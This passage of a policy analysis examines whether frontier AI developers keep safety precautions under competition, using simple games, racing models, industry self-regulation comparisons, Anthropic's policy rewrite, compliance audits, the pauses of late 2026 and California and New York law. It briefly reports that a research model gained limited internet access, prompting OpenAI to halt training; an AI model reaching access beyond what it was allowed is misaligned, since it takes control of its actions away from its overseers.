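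If the evidence clears the model, the developer should relax the safeguards in stages, starting with filters that obstruct legitimate research. Protection of the weights should be relaxed last, because theft is irreversible. Any newer model that was designated by comparison with the cleared one needs its own decision. Clearing Opus 4, for example, would remove one reason for protecting Mythos 5.1 but would not show that Mythos 5.1 is safe.

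## When a company gains by dropping the precaution

A precaution that stays in place until evidence rules out the dangerous capabilities may last for years. During that time, the company has expenses that a rival with no such rule avoids. A simple game shows when the company would gain by dropping the precaution.

### A game with two companies

Two similar companies each sell an AI model whose dangerous capabilities they cannot rule out. Each chooses whether to keep its safeguards or drop them. Four amounts, all in the same units of money, determine what each company will do:

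- c is what a company pays to keep the safeguards.
- g is the business a company takes from its rival if it alone drops them.
- h is the expected loss that each company that drops its safeguards causes to itself and also to its rival.
- f is the penalty a company can expect for dropping them.

The table shows what one company gains or loses.

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps | −c | −c − g − h |
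| Company drops | g − h − f | −2h − f |

If the rival keeps its safeguards, the company does better to keep its own when −c is greater than g − h − f, which rearranges to

h + f > c + g.

If the rival drops its safeguards, comparing the two entries in the right-hand column gives the same inequality. So in this game a company's best choice doesn't depend on what its rival does. Keeping the safeguards is stable only if the harm to the company itself, plus the penalty, exceeds the money it would save and the business it would win by dropping them.

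Suppose c = 1, g = 2 and h = 1, with no penalty. Both companies drop their safeguards and lose 2 each, although they would have lost only 1 each by keeping them. If only one company kept its safeguards, it would lose 4 and the other would gain 1. The penalty f must be more than 2 to make both keep them. If a breach had only a one-in-four chance of being discovered, the penalty on discovery would have to be more than 8.

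If c = 0.2, g = 0 and h = 1, a company that drops the safeguards saves 0.2 but loses 1, so both companies keep them without any rule. Companies can keep a voluntary precaution despite competition if it costs them little and does not drive customers away.

Without a penalty, the two companies together are better off keeping the safeguards whenever 2h exceeds c. Their combined payoff does not depend on g, because one company's gain is the other's loss. With c = 1 and g = 2, both companies drop safeguards they would both prefer to keep whenever h is between 0.5 and 3. A company in that position has a selfish reason to want a law that also binds its rival. The public has a stronger reason, since the game leaves out the harm to everyone else.

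### What the amounts stand for

The cost c covers computing, staff time, blocked requests and delayed releases.

The size of g depends on customers. A biologist may move to a rival if a filter keeps blocking their questions, but a hospital or bank may prefer the supplier with stronger safeguards, which could make g negative. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that customers can put much pressure on companies to be safe, because few can judge how safe a complex AI system is. They also point out that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market.

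The loss h is the company's own share of the expected harm, or s × p × r × H in the notation of the earlier cost formulas. After a disaster, the company would bear its share through lawsuits, public distrust of the whole industry and stricter laws. The loss from lawsuits is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

A precautionary designation is harder to sustain than a confirmed one because h rises with p, the probability that the model is over the threshold. If h is 1 when p is 10 percent, it rises to 10 once the company is certain the model is over the threshold. In the first example, an h of 10 would be enough to make the company keep its safeguards even without a penalty.

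The penalty f includes fines and anything else that hurts only the company dropping its safeguards, such as cancelled contracts, resignations or a reputation for breaking promises. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that employees of technology companies had already shown how much they cared about the social effects of their work. But customers and staff can punish a breach only if they notice it, and a company can easily excuse the breach if it never found its model dangerous.

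Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help rivals cooperate: each company trusts the other to cooperate, both gain a lot from joint restraint, a company that restrains itself alone loses little, a company that exploits its rival's restraint gains little, and both lose a lot if neither shows restraint. Like AI companies, drug companies want to be first to market, yet they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the game, these forces raise h and f.

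### Repeated choices, doubt and weaker testing

Companies face this choice again with every release, so a rival can retaliate. Suppose each company keeps its safeguards until it sees the other drop them, and then drops its own permanently. In the first example, a company that keeps its safeguards loses 1 every round, while one that drops them first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. If the company values each round at δ times the one before, keeping the safeguards is worth −1/(1 − δ) and dropping them is worth 1 − 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping them is at least as good when δ is 2/3 or more, even with no penalty.

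Retaliation works only if the rival finds out. If that takes k rounds, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 2/3. With three-month rounds and δ = 0.9, the threat of retaliation is enough to deter a company if its rival would notice within nine months, but not if noticing would take a year. Retaliation also harms the public, since it leaves both models without safeguards.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about delay. In their game, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and v the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of development.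 The result depends on the effective hazard, a summary of how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − v)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together.
- Between that value and (1 − v)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − v)α, pacing is stable but racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, firms that could sustain a safe pace may still race because each expects the other to. If firms can hide their progress until release, one can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In much of this range, they can then sustain the safe pace only if the delay before the rival responds is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

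The two-company game has no such middle range because a second unprotected model in that game does as much harm as the first. In practice the second may do less, since attackers blocked by one company can already use the other's model. Suppose the first company to drop its safeguards harms each company by 4 and the second adds only 1, with c = 1 and g = 2 as before. A company then does better by 1 to keep its safeguards if its rival keeps them, and better by 2 to drop them if its rival drops them. It should keep them only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. A competitor clause fits this case, but if suspicion alone can trigger it, two companies that both want to keep their safeguards may still drop them.

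The prize can outweigh the danger even when the danger falls only on the company that takes the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* sets out the rules of a race game by Domingos and Han. An unsafe company facing a safe rival earns 2.4 per round to the rival's 0.6 and advances one and a half times as fast. Two safe companies earn 1 each. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what happens if each company must either always play safe or always play unsafe. If unsafe play carries less than a 51.5 percent chance of losing everything, only unsafe play is stable. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, both are stable, and above 92.1 percent only safe play is. The thresholds are high because winning the race is worth 100, far more than a company can earn in the rounds.

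A company can also save c, and perhaps win g, without breaking a promise if it tests less or loosens the threshold or the safeguard standard. Penalizing only the dropping of safeguards makes these options more attractive, so the penalty should also cover inadequate testing.

### More rivals and larger prizes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing.

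Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

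Enmity has much the same effect as g, because it makes losing to a rival worse. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns only its own skill or if everyone's skill is public.

This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who found that openness helps. But the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once. They can use what they learn to decide how much safety to give up, but not to punish a rival later. For companies that choose repeatedly, disclosing whether their safeguards are on may be more useful than disclosing how close their next model is to completion.

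*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one AI developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. It considers three developers that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk for all three. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if they race and 6 percent if a common rule makes them all slow down. If only one slows to that pace, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. One developer slowing down alone therefore achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

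Safety requirements can also lead developers to speed up. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the research share rises from 50 to 75 percent. The risk still falls, but only to 54 percent.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at an assumed speed. The calculation is also about slowing research, which loses a company far more business than filtering a narrow range of biology questions. A company could therefore keep a filter under competition that would make it abandon a slowdown.

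### Promises without penalties: the chemical industry

Other companies can impose the penalty instead of the state. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models companies that can either act independently or make a binding promise to develop AI safely. It finds that these promises lead to good outcomes in a short race if other companies or an institution punish any company that breaks its promise. In the first example above, each company would be better off by 1 if both signed a promise with a penalty of more than 2.

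The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties. Its trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

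King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighting emissions by toxicity and comparing plants of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. Members also improved more slowly relative to their peers, although this difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between firms.

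The firms that joined may have been those that would have struggled to cut pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted membership from conditions at a firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join without directly changing pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They still found no reduction due to the programme. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, by 7 to 9 percent, more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6 percent.

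The American nuclear industry had more success with its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute involved fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them, which kept g low. A regulator also backed the institute, which raised f. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessments of members, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown order.

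AI safety frameworks without outside enforcement resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, because in both, companies set their own goals and judge their own compliance. But there are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical firms, so each has more to lose from damage to the industry's reputation, and a developer may fear causing a catastrophe more than a chemical firm fears routine pollution. On the other hand, breaches may be harder to detect in AI. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because American law made plants report their emissions, and no comparable public record shows how well each developer's safeguards work. The chemical evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt promises without penalties or outside checks, though a weaker one to doubt voluntary precautions in general.

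### A pause that held: recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species without knowing whether the results could endanger public health. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how leading molecular biologists, including Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* in 1974 announcing a voluntary pause on some of these experiments. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules.

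*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting at Asilomar that safety measures would mean fewer research grants and delay progress against cancer. He thought scientists should accept some risk.

Scientists also had a selfish reason for restraint. *Trust in Science*, which notes that many people consider Asilomar a success, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on their field. Such restrictions would have hurt all of them.

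The field was also small, and many of the people involved knew each other. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people at a 1971 summer school in Sicily stayed up until around midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering with Berg. Anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble getting credit for the work without publishing it, which would have revealed the breach.

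AI companies may likewise accept a precaution because they fear the laws that would follow a disaster. A short pause before a planned conference is easier to keep than a precaution with no end date, which is another reason to set a deadline for reviewing a designation. But the biologists competed mainly for scientific credit, while AI companies compete for customers and investment worth billions of dollars. The companies can also change a safeguard without publishing anything that would reveal it.

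## How the commitments have fared under competition

By 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if rivals went ahead without comparable ones. None is known to have used that right. In February 2026, Anthropic instead rewrote its policy so that it would rarely need such an exception.

### The competitor clauses of 2025

Williams and Freund note that the competitor clause in the first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The October 2024 version widened the clause considerably, and that wording was still in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

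| Company | When it may relax its safeguards | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |
| OpenAI | It has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the overall risk | Announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share evidence of this |
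| Google | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specified |

Anthropic reasoned that if a rival's unprotected model was already available, its own would add little to the danger. But a rival only had to be about to pass the threshold, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's system exists, so suspicion alone is less likely to start a race. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far it can lower its safeguards. If two companies made and kept that promise, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's.

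OpenAI came close to this reasoning in August 2025, when it argued that gpt-oss would add little to the open-weight models already available. But it did not need the clause, because it had found that gpt-oss was below the High threshold.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment wording.

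Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping or improving the ASL-3 protections. The old policy would have required Anthropic to reach about level 4 on RAND's security scale at higher thresholds, but the new one only recommends that level for the industry. For novel biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and it recommends that developers be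 able to resist even well-resourced attackers.

Two kinds of public document are meant to make up for the lost commitments. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally, and explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals and the company's progress on each. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments.

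Part of the old competitor clause survives in the rules for Risk Reports. If Anthropic finds that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, neither of which had a vote under the old procedure.

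Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also reversed its starting position. The old policy started from strong future safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Against a rival that will never adopt strong safeguards, both rules lead to the same result. They differ when two companies would each keep strong safeguards as long as the other did. Under the old rule, both companies start with strong safeguards and have no reason to lower them, while under the new rule each waits for the other to raise its safeguards first.

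### When Anthropic would still delay

In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, defined since April 2026 as models that cross the automated-research threshold. The last two rows of the table follow from what the policy omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
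| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
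| The evidence about competitors is unclear | Its best judgment |

The second promise is easy to escape because one secretive or careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Suppose four rivals are close to having such a model, and Anthropic has an independent 90 percent chance of getting strong evidence of good safeguards for each one. The chance that it gets this evidence for all four is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. If the chance for each rival is 50 percent, the chance for all four drops to 6 percent.

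The first promise might have begun to matter in November 2026, when Anthropic determined that it had met the automated-research threshold. But it based that determination on unnamed future models, and it would have struggled to find clear evidence that no competitor was close. The same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, though the two thresholds are not equivalent.

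Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can always do more than it promised. In version 3.4, which is still in force, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. These provisions permit caution that the company was already free to exercise.

Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who can check the company's reasoning. Version 3.0 promised to show the final, unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest of the staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. To compensate, it must now disclose every redaction in the public version, at least in general terms.

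### The duty to act as though a threshold had been passed

The rule behind the Opus 4 decision required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold whenever the company could not show otherwise. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 of the policy do not include this requirement.

For biological weapons, the practical effect has been small so far. Anthropic already had the ASL-3 safeguards, promised to maintain them, and has continued to treat new models as over the threshold when it could not tell whether they were. But it now does this by choice, and the policy would not require it to do the same at the next threshold.

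Doubt now has the opposite effect on the strongest promises, which apply only if Anthropic has determined that the automated-research threshold is met and there is clear or strong evidence about competitors. If Anthropic is unsure about its model or its competitors, it has no duty to delay. It must still describe the doubt, because each Risk Report must set out the evidence and state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

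### The case for the rewrite

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not have helped anyone by stopping model training while its competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has made a longer argument, partly about competition and partly about how rules affect the people who work under them.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable. The ASL-3 requirements pushed many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, and he doubts they would have done so otherwise. But the next level required protecting the weights from state hackers, which could have meant a pause of several years. He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years.

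That created a bad incentive. If declaring a threshold crossed would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model is below it. The earlier cost formula shows how strong the incentive can be. With safeguards that cost 1 unit and prevent 80 percent of an expected harm of 50, a precaution was worthwhile above a 2.5 percent chance that the model was over the threshold. Suppose the next level of safeguards costs 30 units and the harm is ten times larger. The cut-off for the public is then 30/(0.8 × 500), or 7.5 percent, but a company that bears a tenth of the harm would want to act only above 75 percent. If the probability is between those two figures, the company gains by clearing a model that the public would want it to hold back.

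Anthropic's record fits this argument. It declared the automated-research threshold met in November 2026, when doing so required fairly little. In February, under the old rule, it had ruled out the lower automated-research threshold but admitted that the judgment was more subjective than it would have liked.

Making a declaration less burdensome is one way to reduce the incentive. Another is to give the decision to someone who does not profit from the model, which would leave the safeguards in place. Anthropic considered outside review too experimental to require except at a very high level of capability.

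Karnofsky also rejects the idea that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer joint restraint. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would use a pause to overtake them, and that a company pausing alone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. If he is right, a company cannot persuade those rivals to pause by promising to do so itself. He allows that a company could in future be right to pause alone, but he does not think anyone can write down the conditions in advance.

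Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, reacted negatively to the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic had three options: pausing and falling behind, using the competitor clause and being tempted to understate how much risk it was adding, or dropping the commitment openly, which they prefer. Their conclusion depends partly on their existing belief that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. A reader who thought a pause had been a real possibility would see a larger loss in dropping the commitment.

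They also list several drawbacks. Releasing a dangerous model would once have meant visibly breaking a promise. Now Anthropic can acknowledge the high risk and justify the release in a Risk Report, which will attract less attention. Other companies may use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding comparable transparency. Anthropic could also have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability.

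Painter told TIME that the change was understandable but showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. His worry applies even if Anthropic made the best choice available.

### The charge of broken promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old rule. He still thinks the company broke promises and should lose some credibility for it, because people had relied on those promises when deciding whether to support Anthropic.

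His evidence is largely about what Anthropic's employees used to say. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, once told a critic that the policy stated very clearly when the company was committed to pausing. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the conditions for pausing were clear, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise.

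The competitor clause in Anthropic's old policy, which its defenders can cite, made every commitment conditional in principle, but it applied only if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, even if the risk it adds is not small. The old clause gave Anthropic no exemption if it was ahead and its nearest rival was still some way from the threshold. The new policy commits Anthropic in that case only if it has clear evidence of its lead.

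There had been a similar dispute earlier. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it should have had tests for ASL-4 ready before it had an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Critics complained that the company had removed the requirement just before it was due.

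Anthropic argued in the changelog at the time that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels and that it made more sense to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update added the CBRN-4 threshold, so Anthropic did have a threshold to check Opus 4 against. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards before version 3.0 removed them.

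Both episodes weakened trust because a promise about future models is useful only if it still holds when those models arrive. Anthropic did follow its procedure for amending the policy each time, and no model was known to have crossed the line in question.

### Audits of whether companies keep their word

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government in 2023. The researchers divided each promise into specific actions and looked for public evidence that the company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

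These scores depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do, so a company with excellent but secret security would get no credit. This matters most for the weights, where companies have good reasons for some secrecy. The low scores therefore show only that the public had no way to check whether 11 companies protected their weights, not that the companies left them unprotected.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices more broadly. In its December 2025 index, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies, and none received higher than a C+.

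Neither exercise tests whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found that it had fallen short in four ways during its policy's first year. One set of tests was three days late. Staff had replaced some specified tests without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether they had to. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety buffer. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

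Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by changing the rule, for example by allowing more time between tests. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it mainly promised to follow its procedures better. Each rule change may have been sensible, but a later audit against the new policy would have found fewer violations even if the company had behaved the same way.

Anthropic also promises, as it did before version 3.0, to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether the outcomes were safe. For example, it could confirm that the right officers approved a Risk Report on time without assessing whether they should have approved it. To learn whether a company's promises last, auditors would also need to compare its conduct with the older versions of its policy.

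Even the precaution Anthropic kept most firmly had a serious gap. The Next Web reported that the company's weapons classifiers missed contractors' chats for almost a year. None of the policy's revisions in that period allowed for the gap, and outsiders learned of it only afterwards.

### The pauses and delays of late 2026

In the second half of 2026, two companies did what many critics had said no company would do. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training. Eleven days earlier, it had said that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in GPT-6 Astra. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company's frontier training now runs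 without live internet access.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

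The company also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The waiting period addresses the danger behind the automated-research threshold by giving staff time to examine a model before it helps build its successor.

These decisions suggest that some costly restraint is possible despite competition. Anthropic acted alone, and its policy probably did not require a delay at the time. Amodei presents the measures as voluntary first steps towards the laws he proposes. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he now wants companies to slow down.

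Amodei also describes how restraint can help a company recruit. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the two-company game, this recruiting advantage would reduce g, the business that a company gains by dropping its safeguards, or even make it negative. The evidence is his own account, and the method can work only for practices that candidates know about.

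The six-week training delay appears to have little effect on the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, and a delay at one company does not stop the others.

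The estimate covers only the timing. If protection for the weights improves greatly during the six weeks, the risk could fall by more than a delay of two or three days would suggest. Nobody outside Anthropic can judge that until the company reports what the reassigned staff achieved.

The release pause may also have put Anthropic at little disadvantage at first. The company had released Claude Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, and its previous models had come out about two months apart. On that schedule, the pause would start delaying a finished model in early January.

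Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is a weak test of that promise. It is long enough to inconvenience a company that competes on the quality of its newest model, but much shorter than the pause Karnofsky feared the old policy would require.

### Which precautions lasted

The table sorts the main precautions by what happened to them. The costs are rough, because the companies published few figures.

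| Precaution | What happened | Cost at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment safeguards | Kept and extended to cheaper models, with a gap for contractors' chats | Moderate computing costs at first, probably under 1 percent extra later; blocked research |
| OpenAI's High safeguards in biology | Kept and extended to whole model families | Blocked research; computing costs not published |
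| Protection of weights from sophisticated insiders | Removed from the standard eight days before its first use | Not published |
| Tests for ASL-4 before the first ASL-3 model | Dropped less than eight weeks before that model's release | Staff time, and stricter limits on later models |
| Anthropic's threshold for entry-level research | Removed; reports on sabotage risks continued | A full affirmative case for each model over the threshold |
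| Duty to act as though a threshold had been passed | Gone since version 3.0 | Low in biology; possibly a long pause at higher thresholds |
| Implied commitment to pause | Dropped in version 3.0 | Possibly years of delay |
| OpenAI's controls on GPT-6 Astra | Tightened | Delays and limited access |
| Pauses and delays of late 2026 | OpenAI's completed; Anthropic's in progress | From eleven days to at least six weeks of some or all frontier training |

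Companies mostly kept the precautions that required few resources or came to require fewer, and dropped those that might have stopped them from building the next model. The inequality for a stable precaution predicts this pattern. Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest example, because its engineers reduced the computing power needed to run them so much that dropping them would save very little.

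Timing, as well as cost, may explain which commitments Anthropic dropped. Almost all of them were promises about the future, while the safeguards it kept were already running. Withdrawing a promise before it falls due does not make any product less safe that day, whereas switching off a working filter would be an obvious step backwards. The Roadmap may avoid this problem by setting nearer goals. Anthropic has already completed several, including a report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, and an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it finished early despite having been only moderately confident of achieving it. But the company chose these goals because it thought it could reach them, so they do not test what it would do if safety required something it could not afford.

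Competition also cannot explain every change in the table. The insider exclusion may have reflected a sincere belief that theft by employees added little risk, and Anthropic gave technical reasons for changing its research thresholds. Only the changes to the implied pause and the stricter future safeguards, which Anthropic said it could not promise alone, are explicitly linked to rivals.

The late-2026 pauses show that a leading developer will give up weeks of training for safety, sometimes even when no incident has forced it to. The longest pause so far is planned to last about six weeks, and no company has yet accepted a delay without knowing roughly when it would end.

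## What laws and outside reviewers add

The pauses of late 2026 were voluntary, and the companies could end them at any time. By then, California and the European Union had laws covering the companies' safety frameworks, New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and outside reviewers had started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the three laws sets its own capability threshold. They differ in how much they let the developer decide, especially when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous.

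### California: write a framework and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it applies safeguards based on the results, but the developer chooses both the thresholds and the safeguards.

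SB 53 has no default for a model whose capabilities are undetermined. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It is unclear whether a 5 percent chance that a model is over a threshold would meet that definition. New York's law uses the same words. Michael Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, pointed out that this wording lets companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable.

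A developer may rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. Read literally, this requirement would let a company loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and publish that version up to a month later. The company would have trouble hiding the change, though, because it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model.

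Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not provide for a court order to stop a release. The legislature chose this modest design after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

### New York: a ban that became a disclosure law

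New York's legislature first passed a much stricter bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it allowed a court to order the developer to stop.

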